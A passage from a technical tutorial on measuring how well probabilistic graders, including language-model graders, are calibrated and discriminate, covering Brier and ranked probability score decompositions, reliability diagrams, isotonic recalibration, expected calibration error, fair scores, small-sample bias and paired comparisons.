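Pair accuracy also measures how well a grader separates the two outcomes of a yes-or-no question, where it is known as the area under the ROC curve (AUC). At the low/medium cut, AUC is 0.79 for both Bold and Modest. But AUC has no fixed relation to the score, so we can't use it to calculate how much miscalibration worsens the score. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, recommend resolution instead. They also repeat an older criticism that AUC in effect weights errors differently for each forecaster, so it doesn't compare them all by the same standard. Delong and Wüthrich prove a similar result for the Gini index, a related measure popular in insurance.

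### Two solar flare forecasts with similar scores

Dimitriadis and colleagues apply the split to forecasts of whether a solar flare of at least a certain strength would occur the next day. Four institutions made forecasts for days in 2016 and 2017. The uncertainty is 0.211 for all four.

| Source | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
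| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 |

The Korean forecasts score slightly better than the Dublin ones. The Korean probabilities were nearly right but did little to separate days with flares from days without. The Dublin forecasts separated the days almost as well as the Belgian ones, but their probabilities were badly off. If both were perfectly calibrated, Dublin would have the better score, at about 0.159 against 0.176 for Korea. The Korean forecasts are therefore better for someone who needs to use the probabilities immediately, and the Dublin forecasts are better for someone with enough past data to correct them.

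### Skill depends on the reference forecast

A base-rate forecast can be too easy to beat. Siegert examined forecasts of average European summer temperature for 1983 to 2009, a period with a clear warming trend. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees when measured against the long-run distribution of temperatures, but only 0.043 degrees against a tougher reference that used the previous summer's temperature.

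Leutbecher warns that using the sample frequency as the reference forecast can create fictitious skill. This can happen when a test set mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose 80% of the answers to an easy task have a reference grade of 4 or 5, but only 20% of the answers to a hard task do, and each task has 50 answers. A grader that recognises the task and gives 80% for every answer to the easy one and 20% for every answer to the hard one has a Brier score of 0.16. The base-rate forecast of 50% scores 0.25, so the grader's skill is 36%, even though it can't distinguish between answers to the same task.

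Landesberg found a version of this problem in GPT-5's scores, which tracked differences between prompts better than differences between answers to one prompt. Using each task's own frequencies as the reference, or computing reliability and resolution separately for each task, tests whether a grader can judge answers to the same task.

### Drawing a reliability diagram for each cut

A reliability diagram shows one cut. The horizontal axis is the grader's stated probability that the grade lies at or below the cut, and the vertical axis is how often the grade was actually at or below it. Each group of items with the same stated probability is one point. We also draw the diagonal, where the stated probability equals the observed frequency, and a horizontal line at the overall frequency.

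Bold's two diagrams have two points each.

| Cut | Items | Stated (horizontal) | Observed (vertical) | Overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low/medium | 40 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Low/medium | 60 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Medium/high | 40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Medium/high | 60 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Reliability is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, weighted by the number of items. Resolution is the same average, but with distances measured to the horizontal line. A good grader therefore has points close to the diagonal and far from the horizontal line.

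| Where the points lie | What it means at this cut |
|---|---|
| All below the diagonal | Low grades are rarer than stated, so the grader is too strict |
| All above the diagonal | Low grades are more common than stated, so the grader is too generous |
| Above it on the left and below it on the right | The grader is overconfident |
| Below it on the left and above it on the right | The grader is underconfident |
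| Along the horizontal line | The stated probabilities carry no information |

Bold is overconfident at both cuts. The largest gap between its probabilities and the outcomes is at the medium/high cut, where it gave 40 items each a 10% chance of being medium or lower, and 40% of them were. Bold's skill is 23.5% at the low/medium cut but 8.6% at the medium/high cut, and this difference is not visible in the single figure of 16.7%.

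The diagram also shows which groups of items contribute to skill. A group adds to skill if its point is closer to the diagonal than to the horizontal line, and subtracts from it if the point is farther from the diagonal. Bold's point for those 40 items is 0.3 from both lines, so at that cut they neither add to skill nor subtract from it.

A ten-level scale needs nine diagrams, one per threshold, and a team that acts at a single threshold can start with the diagram for that one. Adding a small bar chart of how often the grader states each probability, as Dimitriadis and colleagues do, helps because a point far from the diagonal matters less if it is based on few items.

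### When every distribution is different

Bold's items are unusually easy to group because Bold uses only two distributions. A grader whose probabilities come from its tokens will almost never give two items exactly the same one, so nearly every group will contain a single item, and the observed frequency in that group will be 0 or 1.

Consider six answers at one cut.

| Stated probability | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
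|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome (1 = yes) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If we group identical forecasts, the recalibrated forecasts match the outcomes exactly and have a Brier score of 0. The formula then counts the entire original Brier score, 0.189, as miscalibration and gives the grader the highest possible resolution, 0.25. Any grader that never repeats a probability would get the same resolution, even if it chose its probabilities at random.

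#### Grouping the forecasts into bins

The traditional method is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins and treat all the forecasts in a bin as equal to their average. With two bins that meet at 0.5, the first three answers have an average forecast of 0.25 and a frequency of 1/3. The other three have an average forecast of 0.72 and a frequency of 2/3. The reliability is now 0.005 and the resolution 0.028.

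These figures no longer add up to the Brier score of 0.189, because 0.005 − 0.028 + 0.25 = 0.227. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that binning requires two more terms. We add the within-bin variance of the forecasts and subtract twice their within-bin covariance with the outcomes. For the six answers, these terms are 0.018 and 0.056, and 0.227 + 0.018 − 0.056 = 0.189.

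The mismatch can be large in real data. Stephenson and colleagues pooled 4,928 forecasts of whether the surface of the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal, and found that the usual three terms overstated the Brier score by up to 25% when there were only a few bins. They suggest adding the two extra terms to resolution, which makes resolution less sensitive to bin width. Siegert's subtraction counts the mismatch as reliability instead, so two programs can give different values of reliability and resolution for the same grader and the same bins.

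Wide bins can also hide miscalibration. Suppose half the forecasts in a bin are 60% and come true 50% of the time, while the other half are 80% and come true 90% of the time. Together, the forecasts average 70% and come true 70% of the time, so the bin looks perfectly calibrated. Narrow bins avoid this but bring back the problem of groups that are too small. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a review that found the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", intentionally or not.

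#### Letting the data choose the groups

Dimitriadis and colleagues replace fixed bins with isotonic regression, the method Lyu and Thompson used to correct grades. It assumes only that the frequency of "yes" never falls as the stated probability rises. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm fits the regression to the six answers as follows.

1. Sort the answers by stated probability and write down the outcomes: 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.
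2. The second outcome is higher than the third, which breaks the rule, so replace both with their average: 0, ½, ½, 0, 1, 1.
3. The fourth value is now lower than the pair before it, so average all three: 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1.
4. The values never fall, so stop.

These values are the recalibrated forecasts, and plotting them against the stated probabilities gives the reliability diagram. Each flat stretch works like a bin whose edges come from the data. The method is called CORP, short for "consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and PAV-based", where PAV is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm.

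| Method, for the six answers | Reliability | Resolution | Do the parts add up to 0.189? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping identical forecasts | 0.189 | 0.250 | Yes |
| Two bins | 0.005 | 0.028 | No |
| Isotonic regression | 0.078 | 0.139 | Yes |

The isotonic parts always add up and are never negative, and the method has no settings to choose. Six answers are still far too few, since small samples inflate both reliability and resolution. Dimitriadis and colleagues show how much of a curve's wobble could be chance by drawing a band around the diagonal that covers 90% of the curves a perfectly calibrated forecaster would produce. Only the stretches of the curve outside the band are good evidence of miscalibration.

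Isotonic regression assumes a rising curve, which affects what counts as resolution. If a grader gives good answers low probabilities of being good and bad answers high ones, it has resolution under Murphy's grouping, because someone who knew its record could reverse its forecasts. Isotonic regression can't reverse them, so it gives every item the overall frequency, and the resolution is 0. That is usually the more sensible result for a grader, because nobody plans to reverse its grades.

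The measured reliability depends on the recalibration rule. Siegert turned the European summer forecasts into 27 yes-or-no forecasts of whether a summer would be warmer than the previous one. Their reliability was 0.022 with five bins and 0.010 with a smooth logistic curve. A published reliability is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the rule it used.

### What calibration at every cut can miss

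We can apply isotonic regression at each cut of a rubric and add up the results, but a grader can be calibrated at every cut without being calibrated as a whole. *On Some Aspects of Validation of Probabilistic Prediction* (Talagrand, Candille and Descamps, 2007) defines reliability for the entire distribution, so that whenever a system forecasts a particular distribution, the outcomes should follow that distribution. This is a stronger requirement than calibration at every cut. In a small example, a grader gives each of two distributions to 50 items.

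| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated for the first 50 items | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Observed | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Stated for the other 50 items | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Observed | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

At the low/medium cut, the grader gives 30% for all 100 items, and 30 of them are low. At the medium/high cut, it gives 50% for the first 50 items and 90% for the other 50, and both figures exactly match the observed frequencies. Both reliability diagrams are perfect, so the summed reliability is 0.

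The probabilities for individual levels are still wrong. The grader states a 20% chance of a medium grade for half the items and 60% for the other half, but the frequency is 40% in both. At the low/medium cut, the grader gives all the items the same probability, so an overestimate for some cancels out an underestimate for others.

Checking each level separately would reveal this fault. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) sets out Murphy's split class by class, including a version with isotonic regression that needs no bins. For an ordered scale, this usefully adds to the cuts, especially if a decision depends on one middle level, but it can't replace them because it ignores the order of the levels.

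#### Recalibrating whole distributions

Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, extend the isotonic method to whole distributions. They call one distribution lower than another if its cumulative probability is at least as large at every cut. Their method finds the recalibrated distributions with the best mean score while preserving the order of the stated distributions. Reliability and resolution are then calculated by subtraction, as in Siegert's shortcut. They developed the method for the continuous score, but it also works for the RPS.

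In the example with 50 items in each group, the second distribution is lower than the first, and so are its outcomes. The method can therefore replace both distributions with the observed frequencies. This gives a reliability of 0.04 and a resolution of 0.08, whereas the separate cuts give 0 and 0.04. The RPS is 0.38 in both cases.

Arnold and colleagues prove that the miscalibration their method finds is always at least as large as the sum of the isotonic results over the cuts, and no larger than the result of grouping identical distributions. The results differed considerably for forecasts of the next day's precipitation at Frankfurt Airport, where the score was 0.75 and the uncertainty was 1.21.

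| Method | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping identical distributions | 0.75 | 1.21 |
| Isotonic, whole distributions | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Isotonic, one threshold at a time | 0.16 | 0.62 |

The method relies on putting pairs of distributions in order, but some pairs can't be ordered. A distribution with everything on level 3 is neither lower nor higher than one spread evenly from 1 to 5, because the spread-out distribution has higher cumulative probabilities at the two lower cuts and lower ones at the two upper cuts. If the cumulative probabilities of most pairs cross in this way, the recalibrated distributions have few ordering constraints and end up close to copies of the outcomes, as happens when we group identical forecasts.

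For weather forecasts, Arnold and colleagues avoid this problem by ignoring crossings in the far tails, outside the range of the observed values. That doesn't help on a rubric where both the lowest and highest levels occur, because the observed values then span the whole scale. It makes sense to count how many pairs of a grader's distributions can be ordered before trusting the result. The separate cuts are useful either way, because they show where on the scale the grader goes wrong.

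### What expected calibration error leaves out

Machine-learning papers usually report calibration as a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, we put the stated probabilities into bins and average the absolute gap between the mean stated probability and the observed frequency, weighting each bin by its share of the items:

ECE = Σ *w*|*p* − *o*|.

For Bold, this is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16 at the low/medium cut and 0.18 at the medium/high cut. Many papers instead compute ECE by comparing a model's confidence in its chosen answer with how often that answer is right. Bold is always 90% confident in its most likely grade, which is right 66% of the time, so its ECE by that definition is 0.24.

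ECE uses the same gaps as the reliability term without squaring them, and it does not measure resolution. Modest and the base-rate forecast both have an ECE of 0 at both cuts, so a developer comparing them by ECE alone would have no reason to prefer Modest, despite its skill of 31.9%.

#### Three signals of confidence

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, show how this happens with real models. They gave factual and mathematical questions to five small Qwen2.5 models and compared three signals of whether an answer was correct:

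- **Stated confidence:** the model chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which the researchers converted to probabilities.
- **Internal probe:** a simple classifier read the model's internal state before it began to answer.
- **Agreement:** the model answered ten times, and the researchers measured how far its answers agreed.

The three signals had nearly the same ECE: 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for agreement. Before collecting the results, the researchers had predicted that agreement would be the best calibrated. The differences could be due to chance, but each signal was available for a different set of questions, so the researchers repeated the comparison on the 842 questions that had all three. The models had answered 28% of these correctly.

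| Signal | ECE (10 bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.147 |

On these questions, agreement had twice the ECE of stated confidence but also twice the resolution. The gain in resolution was about five times the loss in reliability, so agreement had the best Brier score. Choosing the signal with the lowest ECE would have meant choosing the least useful one. Compared with always stating 28%, agreement had a skill of about 28% and stated confidence had a skill of 15%.

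Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the average. The 842 questions came from ten model and question-set pairings, and in nine of those pairings the calibrated stated confidence never went above 50%. The models' original statements were hardly more informative. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a label, 87% of replies were 90 or higher, and the numbers had a correlation of only 0.13 with the labels.

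The number of bins also affected the comparison. With ten bins, the probe and stated confidence had nearly equal ECE (0.034 and 0.033), but with 15 bins the probe's was clearly higher (0.050 versus 0.037).

The doubled resolution may understate the advantage of agreement. The researchers calibrated each signal separately for every combination of model and question set, so all three signals reflect how hard each combination was. When the questions are pooled, this shared information adds to each signal's resolution, just as recognising an easy task adds to a grader's. Removing it would take away a larger fraction of stated confidence's resolution than of agreement's.

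The study covers one family of small models and yes-or-no outcomes, so its numbers may not hold for large models that grade on a rubric. Agreement also takes about ten times as much computation. But a low ECE has the same weakness on any scale, so a paper that reports one for a grader should also report the grader's resolution, or at least its skill against the base-rate forecast.

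## How do small samples distort the results?

A verification can have too few grader runs per item, which makes the grader's probabilities imprecise, or too few items with reference grades, which makes the observed frequencies imprecise. Either shortage biases the results as well as making them noisier, and the two need different corrections.

### Too few runs per item

Suppose that over an endless series of runs, a grader would place an answer at or below a cut in a share *p* of them. We run it *M* times and *m* of the grades fall at or below the cut, so we estimate *p* as *m*/*M*. This estimate is right on average and has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*M*. If the outcome is *o*, the expected Brier score is therefore

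E(*m*/*M* − *o*)² = (*p* − *o*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*M*.

The last term is a penalty for using few runs. It is largest when *p* is 0.5, where with five runs it adds 0.25/5 = 0.05 to the score whatever the outcome.

On a rubric, the total penalty is the sum of the penalties at the cuts. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008) show in *On the effect of ensemble size* that a calibrated forecaster with *M* independent runs has an expected RPS (*M* + 1)/*M* times what it would be with infinitely many runs. The table applies this to the example grader, assuming its distribution is the true one.

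| Runs per answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Endless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected RPS | 1.01 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Answering "4" every time would average 0.67 on the same answers. With three runs or fewer, false certainty therefore gets a better raw score than the true distribution.

Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, gives a similar example for an event with a 25% chance. With two runs, a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score if its runs never predict the event. With four runs, it does best if each run has a 17% chance of predicting the event, and with eight runs, 21%. A developer who tunes a grader's temperature on raw scores from a few runs will tend to set it too low.

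Running the grader only a few times per item also makes a calibrated grader look overconfident in a reliability diagram. If *p* is 0.5 for every item and we run the grader twice, about a quarter of the items get an estimated probability of 0 and another quarter get 1, but the outcome is "yes" about half the time in both groups.

#### The fair score

Weather centres have the same problem because they run a forecasting model several times from slightly different starting conditions, which gives a set of forecasts called an ensemble. Their solution is to subtract an estimate of the penalty at each cut:

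fair RPS = Σ [(*m*/*M* − *o*)² − *m*(*M* − *m*)/(*M*²(*M* − 1))].

Over many sets of runs, *m*(*M* − *m*) averages *M*(*M* − 1)*p*(1 − *p*), so the subtracted term averages *p*(1 − *p*)/*M*, which equals the penalty. For example, five runs might give an answer the grades 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 when its reference grade is 4.

| Cut | Runs at or below it | Estimate | Outcome | Squared gap | Correction | Fair score |
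|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Between 4 and 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Sum | | | | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The correction is easier to understand from the other formula for the RPS, which subtracts half the average distance between two draws. The raw score includes the distance between each run and itself, which is always zero, so it subtracts too little for spread. The fair score uses only pairs of different runs. In the example, the average distance between runs is 0.8 with the self-pairs and 1.0 without them.

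At the cut between 3 and 4, one run fell on the wrong side, but the fair score is still 0. Ferro explains that a fair score has to allow this, because otherwise a forecaster who thought an event unlikely could score better by never predicting it. Fair scores are therefore useful when averaged over many items, but not for judging individual items.

The formula doesn't work for a single run, since *M* − 1 is then zero, and Ferro shows that no useful fair score exists in that case. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent draws from one distribution. A bias that affects every run does not violate this assumption, because it is part of the distribution we are testing. But if a program stores the first reply and returns it each time, five runs provide only one independent draw. The correction also doesn't suit a pool of four particular models, because they are not random draws from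 a distribution.

Sometimes the raw score is the right one. *Ensemble forecasts*, a documentation page for the scoring software scoringrules, notes that people usually have to make decisions from the finite set of forecasts they have. If a team will run its grader five times per answer and act on the proportions, the raw score from five runs measures how good those proportions are, whereas the fair score measures the distribution the runs are drawn from.

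The choice between the raw and corrected scores may not matter when two graders have the same number of runs. Ferro reports that the correction lowered the scores of two sets of seasonal rainfall forecasts by about 5% and usually left their order unchanged. The choice matters more when one grader has five runs and the other has 50, or when we compare a grader with the base-rate forecast, whose probabilities don't come from runs. A program that draws five grades at random from the base rates has an expected skill of −20% by the raw score. A grader that is somewhat better than random can therefore have negative skill, as Ferro and colleagues note, citing earlier work by Müller, Weigel and others.

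### Too few labelled items

Suppose a perfectly calibrated grader gives ten items a 50% chance of lying at or below a cut. Exactly five of them will do so only about a quarter of the time. The squared gap between the observed frequency and the stated 50% averages 0.5 × 0.5/10 = 0.025, which is the variance of the observed frequency. If every bin has ten items and a true frequency of 0.5, the reliability at that cut also averages 0.025, however many bins there are. That is nearly as large as the 0.028 that Bold's overconfidence produced at the low/medium cut. With 100 items per bin, the average would be 0.0025.

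Chance also inflates the measured resolution. If a grader sorts 100 items into ten equal bins at random, so that the true frequency is 0.5 in each, the observed frequencies will still differ between bins, and the measured resolution will average 0.0225 instead of 0. The mean score does not have this bias, because the biases in its three parts cancel out.

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, found that the usual formulas overestimate reliability, underestimate uncertainty, and can err in either direction on resolution. The resolution estimate tends to be too high when there are many small bins, but it can be slightly too low when a grader separates the outcomes almost perfectly with only two bins.

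They propose the following corrections, where *o* is the observed frequency in a bin of *n* items and *b* is the frequency among all *N* items.

| Part | Correction |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Subtract *o*(1 − *o*)/(*n* − 1) from each bin's squared gap before averaging |
| Resolution | Do the same, then add *b*(1 − *b*)/(*N* − 1) to the average |
| Uncertainty | Add *b*(1 − *b*)/(*N* − 1) |

If seven of the ten items lie at or below the cut, the squared gap is 0.04 and the correction is 0.7 × 0.3/9 = 0.023, which leaves 0.017. If five do, the squared gap is 0 and the corrected value is −0.028. A negative reliability makes no sense for a single bin, but the negative values bring the average down to 0. Bins with one item can't be corrected. Ferro and Fricker also show that no version of the three parts can be completely unbiased.

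The correction does little to reduce noise in the estimate. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, simulated 100 test sets of 250 forecasts each. The true reliability was 0.034. On average, the usual formula overestimated it by 0.003 and the corrected one was off by 0.001, but both estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.012 across test sets. A single corrected estimate from 250 items could therefore still be far from the true value.

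#### Expected calibration error has a larger bias

Expected calibration error averages absolute gaps, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. For the calibrated grader with ten items per bin, it averages about 0.12. In *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) call this effect "folding", because taking the absolute value makes negative errors positive. In one of their examples, the true gap is 0.010 but the estimates average 0.025. The bias nearly disappears when the true gap is several times the standard error of its estimate.

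Small groups look worse calibrated than large ones even when the grader treats them equally well. If a test set has 2,000 essays by native speakers and 100 by others, a higher calibration error for the 100 is weak evidence of unfairness. The correction that removed the most bias in the researchers' simulations shrinks all the estimated gaps by the same factor. This factor is chosen so that the shrunken gaps plus noise would produce the average gap observed. When there was little bias to remove, the correction sometimes made the estimates slightly less accurate.

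#### Isotonic estimates

Isotonic regression removes the need to choose bins, but it is still biased because we fit the curve to the same outcomes we then use to judge it. If the grader that sorts at random gives 100 different probabilities, its isotonic resolution averages about 0.010. This is less than half the figure for ten bins, but the true value is 0.

Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) showed in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* that a curve fitted by this method to 100 yes-or-no outcomes can have at most 20 levels, or five items per level on average. They expect far fewer levels in typical data. They also point out that the fitted curve has zero calibration error on the items used to fit it, so that figure doesn't measure how well the curve is calibrated on new items.

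The recalibrated score is too optimistic for the same reason. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that the usual calculation overstates how good a forecaster could become through recalibration. Bold's score of 0.312 after recalibration may therefore be partly due to luck.

One remedy is to fit the curve on some items and calculate the scores on others, rotating the groups so that every item is scored. According to *V-ECE* (2026), this replaces the upward bias in calibration error with a downward one, because an imperfectly fitted curve misses some of the miscalibration. Calculating the error with and without this split gives a useful range.

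*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) fits a straight line instead of an isotonic curve. A line has only two numbers to estimate, so it follows chance variation much less closely. It can miss a fault confined to one part of the range, but it allows a test of whether two forecasters differ in calibration or discrimination.

### Comparing two graders on the same items

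The simplest way to compare two graders is to average the differences between their RPS on each item. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √*N*. Economists call the corresponding test the Diebold–Mariano test.

Comparing Bold and Modest shows why the pairing helps. On the 100 items, Bold's mean score was 0.382 and Modest's was 0.312, a difference of 0.070. Modest's probabilities came from these same items, which gives it an advantage, but we can treat them as if they were fixed before the test.

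| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate sets of 100 items | 0.067 | 1.0 |
| Paired differences on the same 100 items | 0.027 | 2.6 |

The difference is clearly larger than the noise when the comparison is paired, meaning both graders are scored on the same answers, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.12. If each grader were scored on a separate set, the difference could easily be chance, and matching the paired precision would take more than six times as many answers per grader. Pairing helps because an answer with a surprising reference grade gives both graders a bad score, and subtracting one score from the other removes the part they share.

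At one cut, if the graders state probabilities *a* and *b* and the outcome is *o*, the difference is

(*a* − *o*)² − (*b* − *o*)² = *a*² − *b*² − 2(*a* − *b*)*o*.

Only *o* is random. If the true probability that *o* = 1 is *q*, the variance of the difference is 4*q*(1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*)². *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) shows this for AI systems that forecast events on prediction markets. The noise grows with the disagreement between the graders, and an item on which they agree provides no evidence about which is better.

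An overall score difference that isn't statistically significant can also hide a significant difference in one part of the score. Dimitriadis and Puke compared inflation forecasts by professional forecasters and consumers in the United States. The professionals scored better overall, but usually not significantly. Their discrimination was significantly better, while the two groups' calibration was similar.

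#### Resampling whole prompts or tasks

These standard errors assume that the items are independent, but test sets often contain several answers to the same prompt. If a grader misunderstands the prompt, it may misgrade all of them. Let each prompt have *r* answers, and let ρ be the correlation between the score differences for two answers to the same prompt. The variance of the mean difference is then larger by a factor of

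1 + (*r* − 1)ρ.

With 50 prompts, four answers to each and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, the variance of the average is 2.5 times what it would be if all the answers were independent. The 200 answers therefore give only as much precision as 80 independent ones.

Resampling takes this into account without a formula:

1. Draw 50 prompts at random from the 50 in the test set, allowing repeats.
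2. Keep all the answers to each prompt drawn, with both graders' scores.
3. Calculate the mean difference.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling individual answers would break up the groups and make the uncertainty range too narrow. If the prompts belong to a few larger tasks and we want conclusions about new tasks, we should resample the tasks. Five tasks are too few for this to work well, however many answers each contains. Repeated grader runs on the same answer must also stay together, because they share a reference grade.

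### Why skill depends on the test set

A skill score divides by the uncertainty, which depends on the mix of reference grades. For example, suppose a grader estimates the probability that an answer is good. For good answers, it gives 80% four times out of five and 20% otherwise; for bad answers, it gives 20% four times out of five and 80% otherwise. The table shows its results on two test sets.

| | Half the answers are good | 90% of the answers are good |
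|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.085 |
| Resolution | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| Skill | 36% | −78% |

The grader treats good answers the same way in both sets, and bad answers too. Its Brier score doesn't change either. But good answers are so common in the second set that 69% of the answers it gives a 20% chance of being good are good. The grader goes from perfectly calibrated on the first set to much worse than the base-rate forecast on the second. Isotonic estimates are also sensitive to the mix of classes. In a numerical check by Prati and Johari, duplicating the items of one class changed both isotonic reliability and resolution.

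Researchers often build test sets with equal numbers of each grade so that every level has enough examples. Such a set can misrepresent how well calibrated the grader is in use, especially on a severity scale whose top levels are rare. If we know how common each grade is in use, we can weight each item by its grade's share in use divided by that grade's share in the test set. This works if the grader treats items of a given grade similarly in both settings. Skill scores from different test sets are not comparable without an adjustment like this, so a paper that reports a skill score should also report the mix of reference grades.

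### How many items does a comparison need?

The number of items depends on the difference we want to detect, Δ, and the standard deviation of the paired differences, *s*:

*N* = (2.8 × *s*/Δ)².

The 2.8 is 1.96 + 0.84, which gives a two-sided test at the 5% level an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ. We can estimate *s* from a small pilot. For Bold and Modest, *s* is 0.267, which gives the following numbers.

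| Difference in mean RPS | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | about 115 |
| 0.05 | about 225 |
| 0.02 | about 1,400 |
| 0.01 | about 5,600 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many items. Comparing two versions of the same grader usually takes fewer items than the table lists, because their probabilities are similar and *s* is therefore smaller.

Without a pilot, the variance formula for one cut gives a rough estimate of the sample size needed. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume that two forecasters' probabilities differ by 0.15 and that the event has a 50% chance. A one-sided test then needs 348 questions to detect a Brier score difference of 0.02, and 1,392 to detect a difference of 0.01. In their simulation with about 350 questions, three artificial forecasters with better information than the market beat its score by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of the differences was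 statistically significant.

When each prompt has several answers, the number of answers needed rises by the same factor as the variance. With four answers per prompt and a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, detecting an RPS difference of 0.05 takes about 225 × 2.5 ≈ 560 answers, or 140 prompts.

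## What if human raters disagree about the right grade?

The methods described so far compare a grader with one reference grade per item, but people who grade the same item often disagree. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ratings of 400 commit messages, which are programmers' descriptions of changes to their code. Six volunteers had rated each message from 0 to 4 on how well it described the change and how well it explained the reason for it. All six gave the same rating for the description on 8.5% of the messages, and for the reason on 21%. On nearly half of the messages, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two levels apart.

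Most studies treat the median or most common grade as the correct one. Whether that makes sense depends on why the raters disagreed.

### Error and real variation

Raters may disagree because some of them are tired, overlook a fault or misread the rubric. In that case, the item has one correct grade, and the grader's distribution should give the probability that each level is correct. If the evidence for a 4 is strong, the grader should put nearly all its probability on 4, however much the raters differ.

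Careful raters who understand both the item and the rubric can also disagree because their judgements really differ. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, give the example of an online comment that criticises men for using insulting names for their girlfriends. Two of five raters marked it offensive and three marked it not offensive. Some raters may object to the insults it quotes, while others may consider what the writer meant. In such cases, a grader's distribution should match the share of raters who would choose each level.

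Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that researchers use the same probabilities to express a model's confidence and to predict how human raters will split. These two uses call for different tests. Suppose a grader gives each of 100 answers a 50% chance of a 3 and a 50% chance of a 4. Raters might split evenly between 3 and 4 on every answer, or they might agree on every answer, with 50 answers getting a 3 and 50 getting a 4.

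Suppose half the reference grades are 3s and a calibrated grader has a mean RPS of 0.25. No grader could do better if raters are evenly split on every answer, but a better grader could score 0 if they always agree. We can't tell these cases apart with one rater per answer. We can with two, because they would disagree on about half the answers in the first case and on none in the second.

### How much of the score comes from the raters?

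When an item has several raters, we can score the grader against each of them and take the average. Let *H*ₖ be the share of raters who gave the item a grade of *k* or lower. At cut *k*, the outcome is 1 for that share of the raters and 0 for the rest. The formula from the proof that the RPS is proper therefore applies, with *H*ₖ in place of the true probability. Adding up the cuts gives

mean RPS over the raters = Σ (*P*ₖ − *H*ₖ)² + Σ *H*ₖ(1 − *H*ₖ).

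The first sum is the squared distance between the grader's cumulative distribution and the raters'. The second depends only on how spread out the raters' grades are, so no grader can bring the total below it.

Suppose five raters give an answer 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The table compares a grader that gives 4 a probability of 1 with the example grader, whose distribution was 0.02, 0.08, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.25.

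| Cut | Share of raters at or below it | Floor | Squared gap, certain of 4 | Squared gap, example grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0004 |
| Between 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Between 3 and 4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.0100 |
| Between 4 and 5 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Sum | | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.0229 |

The grader that puts all its probability on 4 scores 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60. This is also its mean absolute error, because it is one level away from three of the five raters. The example grader scores 0.42, close to the best possible score of 0.40.

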